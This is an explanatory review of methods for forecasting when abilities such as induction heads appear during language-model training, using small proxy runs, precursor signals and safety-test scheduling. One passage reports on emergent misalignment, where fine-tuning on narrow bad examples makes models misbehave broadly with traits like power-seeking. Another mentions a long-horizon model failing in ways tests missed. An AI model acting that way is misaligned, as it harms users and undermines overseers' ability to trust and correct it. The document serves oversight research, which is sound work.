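An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so previous-token heads are a natural place to look for early warning of induction heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this dependence by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from trained models. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this reduced accuracy on an artificial induction test from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing a matched set of random heads. The results for two other models are less clear. OLMo scored only 1% before any heads were removed, and in OLMoE removing random heads caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

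Howe's preprint, dated July 2026, uses this dependence to make a forecast. The 30 transformers described earlier, identical except for their seeds, trained on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Howe added 15 runs that could not form induction heads, so any warning in them is a false alarm. Ten of these runs used the same language without the repetition, and five had only one layer.

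The precursor counted as present when a first-layer head put at least 10% of its attention on the previous token. The transition counted as complete when the model's loss on repeated tokens was at least 2 below its loss on new tokens at two checks in a row.

Across the 30 seeds, runs with earlier precursors almost always had earlier induction heads (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the induction heads, about 15% of the time to the transition.

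The training loss was a much worse warning. Howe picked the best loss threshold in hindsight, and it ranked the runs just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the transition while it was happening. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict its timing either (correlation −0.03).

None of the 15 blocked runs produced a false alarm. Howe had expected the ten two-layer runs to form previous-token heads anyway, but they didn't, because a model can predict this language from the current token alone and attending to the previous one doesn't improve its predictions.

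### Blind tests and a language that fools the precursor

Howe used half of the 30 runs to set an interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor, and all 15 of the remaining transitions fell inside it. Howe then fixed the rule in writing and applied it once to each of two new groups of runs:

| New setting | Transitions inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model (320 instead of 256), less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
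| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Howe then built a language meant to make the rule fail. Each token depends on the previous two, so attending to the previous token helps prediction even when nothing repeats. All ten blocked runs trained on this language formed the precursor, between steps 650 and 4,400, and all ten were false alarms.

The repaired rule required both the previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying at the same check. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs in each language. It also ranked the ten unblocked runs in the new language perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all of Howe's tests, it raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% is still plausible.

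Ordinary text is probably closer to the language in which the precursor was misleading, since two words of context predict the next word better than one. A developer should therefore expect previous-token heads to form in a real run for reasons unrelated to induction, and should use the combined rule.

### Why a fixed offset fails and a multiple works

The gap between precursor and transition more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. The offset of about 975 steps held in the two blind tests only because neither test changed how fast the model learned.

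Howe then looked for a pattern that held across all the settings. In 80 runs, the precursor appeared at a median of 84.3% of the time to the transition, and always between 74% and 90%. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the rule:

step of the transition ≈ 1.19 × step of the precursor

Suppose the precursor appears at step 5,500 and the transition follows at step 6,475. If a smaller batch makes everything take 2.3 times as many steps, the precursor appears at step 12,650 and the transition at about 14,900. The fixed offset would predict a transition between steps 13,475 and 13,775, more than 1,000 steps too early. The multiple would predict one at about step 15,050.

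Howe found this rule by examining finished runs, so it needed a blind test. Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's step and chose a learning rate that no earlier run had used. All five transitions fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the precursor's step. Five out of five is encouraging but also compatible with an interval that works only 55% of the time.

The interval is also wide. For a precursor at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to 7,480, nearly as wide as the full range of dates across Howe's 30 seeds (5,650 to 7,400). If the proxy and the full run share all their settings, the interval adds little to what a few proxy runs already show. It is more useful when the two runs learn at different speeds, as they often do when each uses its own best learning rate.

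Howe has no explanation for the 84%. One hypothesis is that other patterns in the text compete with the circuit for the optimizer's updates, which delays both the precursor and the transition proportionally.

### Does the multiple hold in larger models?

The order of events can help correct the forecast. In Howe's five Pythia models, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37 at the last checkpoint before induction heads formed. Two generations of OLMo also had a checkpoint where the previous-token head was in place but the copying ability was weak or absent.

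The multiple looks less secure. In the Pythia models, the precursor came one to eight checkpoints before the transition. Pythia's early checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so if Howe measured all of them, a lead of even two checkpoints means the transition came about twice as late as the precursor or later, well outside the interval of 1.11 to 1.36. The likely reason, as noted above, is that previous-token heads are useful early in training on real text. All 80 runs behind the rule were small transformers trained on artificial languages.

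Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, another single-author preprint, gives a more optimistic result on public models. Dong proposes that a circuit forms when its last missing parts line up in a single attempt, and that a circuit with one part missing is nearly useless. In Pythia models, removing one part left a median of 17% of the ability. Under this theory, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls as e^(−βK), where K is the number of missing parts and β is a measured constant. Dong estimates β at about 0.23 for real models, so each missing part cuts the chance by about a fifth.

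Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, froze them, and used the previous-token score to estimate when induction appeared in six other Pythia and OLMo models. The median error was 5%, and it ranged from 4.4% to 13% when Dong varied the thresholds and the interpolation method. With randomly chosen heads, the error was 42.5%, no better than guessing.

This is the best evidence that constants fitted on some models can predict when a transition happens in others, but the test is easier than it looks. The true dates are interpolated between widely spaced checkpoints, so a 5% error is measured against an estimate. The held-out Pythia models also have the same batch size and context length as the models used for fitting. And the test can't measure false alarms, because a date error can be calculated only for a model that gains the ability.

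Dong also gives a reason to think that an overdue transition may never happen. Dong trained Pythia models on plain text for various lengths of time before adding the repeated passages that teach copying. The longer the delay, the longer the models took to learn copying, and past a certain step they never learned it. Their validation loss fell smoothly throughout.

### Minutes of notice, or days

Suppose a full run trains on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days at a constant speed. It processes the first 1 billion tokens in about 13 minutes. If the 1.19 rule holds, the precursor of a transition at 1 billion tokens appears after about 11 minutes.

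| Transition comes at | Time since start | Precursor appears | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 13 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 billion tokens | 22 hours | 18 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5 trillion tokens | 45 days | 38 days | 7 days |

Two minutes is too short for anyone to make a decision, but the developer could program the run to save extra checkpoints as soon as the precursor appears. The developer could also correct a mistake at this point by rerunning only the first 13 minutes. For a transition at 5 trillion tokens, the developer would have a week to prepare tests or pause the run, and Howe's interval would put the event between day 42 and day 51. But the rule comes entirely from induction heads, which form early, and nobody has measured the ratio for a late transition.

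The developer also has to check for the precursor at intervals shorter than its lead time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion total parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at about 33.6 million tokens per step. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens. A transition at 1 billion tokens would come at step 30, and Aoyama and colleagues' timing law predicts that induction heads would form at about step 100 for this batch size and context length. Both are before the first regular checkpoint. If induction heads instead always take about 800 steps to form, they would appear between the third and fourth checkpoints, and the precursor would appear about 130 steps earlier, which is half the interval between checkpoints.

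These figures extend the rule far beyond the models it was tested on, and the most direct evidence on transitions comes from models of at most about 12 billion parameters. Checking inside the training loop would avoid the spacing problem and take little compute, because Dong's scores require only one forward pass.

### What Howe says is missing for frontier use

Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for frontier models, and names four gaps. The first is that researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry safety researchers, though they do know those of induction heads. Finding them requires studying network internals for each ability.

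False alarms are also a problem, because a frontier developer trains one full run and can't compare it with copies in which the ability was blocked. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs, by removing the text that teaches an ability or by changing the architecture so that the ability can't form. Proxies are well suited to this because a developer can afford to train dozens of small blocked models. No one has tested whether a false-alarm rate measured on small models would apply to a large one.

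Changes to the training recipe are a third gap. Any change that alters the speed of learning can break a rule with fixed numbers, so Howe recommends retesting the rule after each one. Large runs do change midway. For example, the K2-Horizon team switched to a new mixture of training text after 210,000 steps and warmed the learning rate up again over the next 1,000 steps.

Nobody knows whether the 84% depends on the architecture or the ability. Howe also notes that the evidence covers only one ability, two-layer models and artificial languages, and that the blind tests changed only one or two settings at a time. Howe recorded the predictions before each test, but in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party. No independent group has repeated the experiments.

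### A fault that showed first against the proxy's curve

Early measurements on the full run can also show that the proxy no longer predicts it well. Loss-curve collapse makes this possible because a finished small run shows the normalised loss to expect from the large run at each point in training. Bergsma and colleagues describe such a case in the Celerity family, in a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 420 billion tokens, or 234 per parameter.

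On its own, this run's loss curve showed a sudden rise only after 90% of training, and only when the researchers smoothed it. Comparing it with the reference curve from the finished 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to drift at about 60%, roughly 125 billion tokens earlier. Knowing the earlier date also helped the researchers find the cause, because otherwise they would have suspected repeated text late in the data. The drift had started when the job restarted on a new allocation of computers. By testing different batch sizes, the researchers traced it to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the computers split the batch in certain ways. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the run followed the reference curve closely.

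This comparison requires the final loss, which isn't known during training. Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by finding the value that best aligns the large run's curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. A fault that began before then could distort the estimate, which would partly mask the fault.

One fault is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, and some departures are harmless, such as early ones caused by warm-up. Larger Celerity models also departed late in the same band as the faulty run, but their loss was lower than expected while the faulty run's was higher, so the direction may help to tell the two apart. A departure doesn't show which transition might be affected, but it is a good reason to stop trusting dates taken from the proxy.

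The same alignment can correct a forecast for an ability that appears at a particular loss. In the earlier example, a 1% error in the predicted final loss shifted the date by about 20%, and partial curves from the full run should reduce that error. In tests on models of 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters, estimates from the first 30% and 10% of training were accurate enough to pick nearly the best weight decay. But choosing between settings is easier than predicting a loss to within 1%. The ability in the earlier example was also due 15% of the way through training, before the part the researchers normally use for alignment.

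### Other warning signals

Monitoring the weight updates can also catch faults. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run with a deliberately planted fault. The spectra of the updates, which show how strongly they concentrate in a few directions, left their normal range about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the overall size of the gradient were still falling. As with Celerity, a single faulty run can show how early a warning came, but not how often the method gives false alarms.

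Much of the work on warning signs for abilities concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns the rule behind them. Howe tested forecasts on 466 grokking runs and found that signals that worked under one set of conditions often failed under another. The overall size of the weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when Howe held that size fixed. A combination of signals, chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, had a median lead time of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs but failed in the same way when the size was fixed. A third signal initially showed a lead time of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms on new runs in which grokking was blocked, and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's changes to training. Thresholds fitted on image tasks didn't work on arithmetic tasks, and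 vice versa.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a signal that can be measured without knowing the circuit. The signal is how much the final weights differ when a model is updated on two batches of data in one order and then, from the same starting point, in the opposite order. This difference is larger when the loss surface is strongly curved. In transformers of about 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, it rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets. On a task of translating commands into actions, it rose first in 11 of 12, and the twelfth gave no usable warning.

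On the command task, the lead followed a fitted formula, where t is the step at which grokking happens:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

For grokking at step 10,000, this gives a lead of about 7,800 steps. The formula can't be extended to slow runs, because for grokking after about step 39,000 it gives a lead longer than all the training before grokking. Long leads also make it hard to predict when grokking will happen. In the slowest runs, 90% to 97% of the steps to grokking still remained when the signal rose. A signal at step 1,000 would then mean grokking at about step 10,000 if 90% remained, or step 33,000 if 97% remained. These figures cover only runs that grokked, so they don't show how often the signal rises in runs that never grok.

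Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer derived a signal and tried it on four kinds of transition, but did not report lead times or false alarms.

The most careful measurement of false alarms in models of useful size comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues looked for signs of it inside four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found directions in each model's activations that correspond to seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction. They trained a predictor on runs with four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints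 from runs with three others.

The predictor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. All five wrong flags came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. But across the 24 dangerous runs, the first warning came before the bad behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. The predictor takes little compute and can help decide which checkpoints to test, but it gives little advance notice.

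Nghiem and colleagues also calibrated their predictor on smaller models and applied it to larger ones, as a developer with a proxy would want to do. It worked well on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but on a Qwen model of the same size, the version that had done best on the small models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it on the Qwen model's own fine-tuning runs, it missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints. A developer can get that calibration data by repeating a fine-tuning run, but can't repeat a full pretraining run.

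## How much monitoring of the full run could a developer skip?

A proxy saves compute only if it uses less than the measurements it replaces. Short tests of a large model use less compute than a proxy does. A proxy can save compute on slower work, such as tracing circuits, but the tests that use the most compute require abilities that a small model doesn't have.

### What each kind of measurement costs

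Suppose a full run trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and the developer wants to test it at 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) estimates that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reading a token without learning from it takes about two, so reading a test token takes a third as much computation as training on a token. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than reading it, and the upper figures in the table assume that writing takes ten times as much chip time. The test sizes are also assumptions.

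| Measurement at 1,000 checkpoints | Tokens per checkpoint | Share of the full run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the weights | None | Almost none |
| Scoring attention heads on repeated random text | 100,000 | 0.0003% |
| Short questions | 10 million | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 1 billion | 3% to 33% |
| Sampling the loss landscape | 4 billion, at the full training cost | 40% |

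At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes 2 terabytes and all 1,000 take 2 petabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them all costs $40,000 a month, which is small next to the cost of such a run. Sampling the loss landscape takes a lot of compute because the developer has to calculate gradients at thousands of weight settings near each checkpoint. The table assumes 4,000 settings per checkpoint and 1 million tokens per setting.

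A proxy an eighth as wide as the full model, with the same number of layers, takes about 1/64 of the compute per token. Training it on all of the text takes about 1.6% of the full run's compute. Testing all 1,000 checkpoints of the full run with short questions takes at most 0.3%, so the proxy takes about five times as much compute as the tests it would replace. Training the proxy on only the first 2% of the tokens takes about 0.03%, which is also more than the tests it would replace. Only 20 of the checkpoints fall in that part of training, and short tests on those take less than 0.01%.

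Sampling the loss landscape would take 0.6% of the full run's compute on a proxy, compared with 40% on the full model. That saving is useful only if the two models' stage boundaries match, which researchers haven't yet tested across model sizes. A proxy could similarly help with circuit tracing, which took too much compute for Tigges and colleagues to do on the two largest Pythia models.

Long tasks offer the largest saving that matters, but a proxy that can't finish a long programming task scores zero at every checkpoint, so it can't be used to predict when the full model's transition will happen. The full model's checkpoints are also awkward to test on long tasks, because a model fresh from pretraining needs extra training before it follows instructions reliably. The table leaves out that training and the staff time it takes.

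Many developers have already paid for proxy runs to tune hyperparameters. Blake and colleagues say a typical muP tuning sweep takes a few hundred runs at most, which together usually cost less than one run of the target model. Saving extra checkpoints from those runs costs almost nothing more. The proxies can also be small. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes tuning on a proxy of 39 million parameters, and a model of 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter took about six hours on one Cerebras machine. Most sweep runs use settings that the full run won't, but that variation would show how the timing of transitions changes with the learning rate.

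The proxy's running time can matter more than the compute it uses, because the proxy has to finish before its forecast is useful. If the full run takes 90 days on a whole cluster, a full-length proxy that uses 1/64 of the compute takes about six days on a quarter of that cluster, provided such a small model can use that many chips efficiently.

A developer can also date most transitions without a forecast by saving all 1,000 checkpoints but testing only every hundredth. When a score changes between two tests, the developer tests the checkpoint halfway between them and keeps halving the gap. Seven more tests locate the change to a single checkpoint. The developer may learn about the change a tenth of the run late, which is fine for research but bad if the new ability is dangerous.

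### What developers forecast from small runs

Developers make forecasts from small runs, and some are very accurate. The forecasts they publish are about how good the finished model will be.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early example. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

final loss = a × C^b + c

where C is training compute, to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the final loss on a held-out collection of code matched closely. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, which ask for short Python functions, from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It registered these predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

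The HumanEval forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and the fit needed problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore does not cover skills that small models lack entirely. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning task on which larger models had scored worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

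Marin, an open project that trains language models, has since published a more detailed test called Delphi. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, using runs with about 1/300 of its compute. The final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. The small models' benchmark scores stayed near chance, but the probabilities they gave to right answers improved smoothly, so the team extrapolated those probabilities and converted the results into scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) similarly extrapolates benchmark accuracy to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger.

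Forecasts from the same data can differ widely depending on the formula used. *Meta Models* (2026) reanalysed the Delphi suite, fitting several methods to 81 small runs and predicting the loss of seven larger ones. The average error was 0.009 for the best method, 0.018 for Marin's own earlier forecast and 0.149 for the Chinchilla formula, a standard scaling law. The best method's error grew as it extrapolated further, from 0.005 at the smallest predicted budget to 0.032 at the largest.

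These errors become much larger when a developer uses the predicted loss to predict when an ability will appear, assuming it appears at a fixed loss. On the flat loss curve in the earlier example, with a final loss of 2.3, an error of 0.018 changes the predicted timing by about 17%, and an error of 0.149 changes it by a factor of about 3.5.

Forecasts of final loss also depend on good settings. Lourie and colleagues tried several formulas for how settings affect the loss of larger models, and none did as well as the scaling law does at predicting only the loss at the best settings. Marin's forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters was a milder miss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, and the finished model reached a lower loss.

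Some developers publish the rules they use to carry settings from small runs to large ones. Meta reported that the settings it chose for Llama 4 with its MetaP technique transferred well across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), from the Ling team at Inclusion AI, describes a "wind tunnel" of standard small experiments that test ideas for a trillion-parameter model with under 1% of the compute of a full run. The experiments behind Ling's learning-rate and batch-size rules used up to 3 × 10^20 operations, about 1/30,000 of the compute of a trillion-parameter run.

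A recipe that forecasts the final loss well can still give poor forecasts of when early transitions happen. Delphi's recipe raises the learning rate over the first 10% of each run, so warm-up in the 7-billion-token run ends at 0.7 billion tokens. If the largest run followed the same rule, its learning rate was still rising at 60 billion tokens, long after induction heads normally form. Marin has published intermediate checkpoints from the suite, so outsiders could look for transitions in models about twice the size of the largest Pythia model.

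### How developers schedule safety tests

Safety policies usually call for tests during training, but on a fixed schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that companies typically plan evaluations during training and before and after deployment. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each promise in their policies to test for dangerous capabilities during development.

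OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework contained the most specific schedule. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes a commitment to evaluate frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. If effective compute is proportional to tokens, a run that goes from 10 billion to 10 trillion tokens needs ten tests. The first tests are close together, which suits early transitions like the formation of induction heads, but half the run passes between the last two.

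The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the risk level OpenAI calls Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can only follow that rule if it learns during the run that the model has reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", with a suite of evaluations before deployment.

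Public documents don't show any developer scheduling safety tests around transitions it has forecast from a small run. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under this approach, a developer would have reason to test the full run earlier if a proxy gained a dangerous ability, but no comparable reason to skip a test if the proxy didn't gain it.

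### Changes that break the match

The forecasts described so far assume that the full run follows a plan the proxy can copy. Large runs often depart from it.

Developers change the training text during the run. The Ling team raised the share of reasoning data from 32% to 46% over 20 trillion tokens, so if the rise was steady, a proxy that stopped after the first 2% of tokens would have trained on about 32.3% reasoning data. Bergsma and colleagues note that most language models now get special data late in training, such as mathematics, code, instructions or the training sets of benchmarks. A full-length proxy can make these switches at the same token counts as the full run. A shorter proxy can match either the token count or the fraction of training at which each switch happens, but not both, and nobody has established which choice preserves the timing of transitions. *Delphi Midtraining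 Interactive Scaling*, which predicts how far extra training will lower the loss on mathematics, avoids the problem by fitting a separate curve to each run's early results.

When the loss spikes, engineers use their judgment to decide whether the model has recovered or whether to restart from an earlier checkpoint, as Bergsma and colleagues point out. If they restart and also lower the learning rate, every later transition in the full run probably moves, and the dates forecast from the proxy no longer apply. Some teams choose the learning rate during the run. The Falcon team tried several rates and continued with whichever run was doing best after warm-up.

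The proxy and the full run can also end differently. The Ling team merges several checkpoints at the end of pretraining instead of lowering the learning rate. An ability that normally appears when the learning rate falls may then appear only in the merged model, so a proxy with an ordinary schedule would forecast it at a step where it doesn't appear.

A change to the training recipe can also have a larger effect on the full run than on the proxy. For example, Apte changed the weight decay rule, and the training time this saved generally grew with model size. A developer who tested that change on a small proxy would underestimate how much sooner it lets the full run reach a given loss.

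The Ling team found that mixture-of-experts models do best at large scale with bigger batches and lower learning rates than ordinary models, so an ordinary model is a poor proxy for a mixture-of-experts model. Even a forecast from a smaller model in the same family needs a correction. The smallest Ling 2.0 model used a batch size of 4,400, and the largest used 18,144. By Aoyama and colleagues' timing law, this difference alone would make induction heads form after about 2.4 times as many tokens in the largest model.

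Even under published transfer rules, the timing of transitions could shift. *Complete-muE* (2026) tests a set of rules for mixtures of experts on proxies of width 128. Many learning rates gave nearly the same loss, so the researchers checked whether the range of good rates, rather than the single best rate, matched across models. Two rates within that range can produce equally good models, but in Howe's experiments halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time to induction.

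Reinforcement learning after pretraining is probably the largest gap, because the evidence for matched proxies comes almost entirely from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. A small model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so it may show no transition where a large model shows several. Reinforcement learning runs of frontier models were also among the workloads OpenAI considered highest-risk. In August 2026, it wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on these runs and on internal use of the models. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use and paused access.

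### Abilities without a single marker

Some alignment researchers doubt that the behaviours most relevant to safety have transitions whose timing is worth predicting. They expect a model to learn these behaviours through changes spread across a large share of its weights, either gradually or in a huge number of tiny transitions that add up to a smooth change. If 200 small skills each raise a test score by half a point at times scattered through the run, the score rises in nearly a straight line, and no single transition justifies close measurement.

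These sceptics also have a simpler explanation for the stages that researchers found in the 3-million-parameter language model. They say some skills depend on others, as induction heads do on previous-token heads, and the model can't learn longer word sequences until it can use word positions. Each skill follows its own S-shaped curve, and the network as a whole never reorganises. If they are right, a small model would still show the order in which a larger one learns these skills, because the skills depend on one another in the same way at every size.

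The two sides also disagree about how sudden the known transitions are, partly because they measure duration differently. The sceptics estimate that every known transition takes at least about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 100,000 steps, 5% of that scale is a factor of 1.8, so a change that starts at step 1,000 ends at about step 1,800. Those 800 steps are long compared with the 1,000 before them, but they are less than 1% of the run.

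The main reply comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how networks' structure forms during training. Its supporters expect transitions to come in a range of sizes. The formation of induction heads is a large transition because it changes how the whole network uses its input. Toy networks go through small transitions as they learn to pack several features into the same few neurons. Supporters hope to work down from large transitions to small ones as their tools improve. They concede that the programme could fail to help with safety if the range has a wide gap and everything that matters for safety lies below it.

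Current evidence supports each side for different abilities. Copying a repeated sequence depends on a few attention heads, and it is worth forecasting when that ability will appear in training. For standard benchmarks, Marin's smooth probabilities fit the sceptics' view better, and a developer would do better to extrapolate a curve than to forecast a date. Nobody has shown which description fits deception or the ability to write software exploits. The developer has to test the full run for those at regular intervals, because there is no known marker to look for in a proxy run.

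### A protocol

A developer could still use proxies to decide which parts of the full run to monitor closely. The following plan uses three widths so that the developer can catch a bad forecast with little compute before the full run starts. The compute figures are shares of the full run's total, and each column assumes that every seed trains for the length shown.

| Proxy width | Seeds | First 2% of the tokens | Same tokens per parameter | All of the tokens |
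|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the full run | 8 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 3.1% |
| 1/8 | 4 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 6.3% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.78% | 12.5% |
| Total | 14 | 0.44% | 0.89% | 21.9% |

Training both of the shorter sets takes about 1.3% of the full run's compute. For a run of a trillion parameters, the proxies would have roughly 4, 16 and 63 billion parameters. The most direct evidence on transitions covers models only up to about 12 billion parameters, so training the two larger proxies would also be a new test of whether the timing of transitions holds across model sizes.

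1. **Define the events.** The developer chooses a test and a threshold for each transition, and uses the same ones at every size. A few extra runs at the smallest size leave out the text that teaches the ability, to measure false alarms.
2. **Forecast the largest proxy.** The developer trains the two smaller sizes, matched to the full run as closely as possible, and dates each transition in steps, tokens, fraction of training and loss. These dates give a forecast for the largest proxy on each time axis. The developer then trains that proxy and drops any axis that gave a wrong forecast.
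3. **Write down the windows.** For each transition, the developer records the time axis, the earliest and latest expected dates, and the chance that the transition won't happen. An outside party should hold the record, since nobody can check a forecast that its maker is free to edit.
4. **Measure the full run.** The developer saves and tests checkpoints densely inside the windows and sparsely outside them. Early precursors, where researchers know them, can narrow a window during the run.

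For example, suppose induction heads form at a median of 3.0 billion tokens in the narrowest proxies, 2.7 billion in the middle ones and 2.43 billion in the widest, or 10% earlier with each doubling of width. The full run is four times as wide as the widest proxy, so the median would fall to 1.97 billion tokens if the trend continues, or stay at 2.43 billion if it stops. If seeds differ by 15% either way, the window runs from about 1.7 to 2.8 billion tokens. That is about 33 steps in a run with 33.6 million tokens per step, like K2-Horizon. Saving a checkpoint at each of them would take 66 terabytes for a trillion parameters at two bytes each.

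A developer who forecasts five transitions, tests 20 checkpoints in each window and spreads 50 more tests over the rest of the run would need 150 tests instead of 1,000. Skipping 85% of the tests saves less than 0.3% of the run's compute if the questions are short, while the ladder uses 1.3%. But the forecasts let the developer date the transitions more precisely. If the 1,000 checkpoints were evenly spaced over 10 trillion tokens, they would be 10 billion tokens apart, and the whole induction window would fall before the first one.

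The 50 tests outside the windows are the only protection against a transition that the proxies missed, so the developer shouldn't cut them to save money. If one of them reveals a transition outside its window, the developer can date it by testing saved checkpoints, halving the gap each time. The other forecasts on the same time axis are then suspect, and the developer should go back to evenly spaced tests for the rest of the run.
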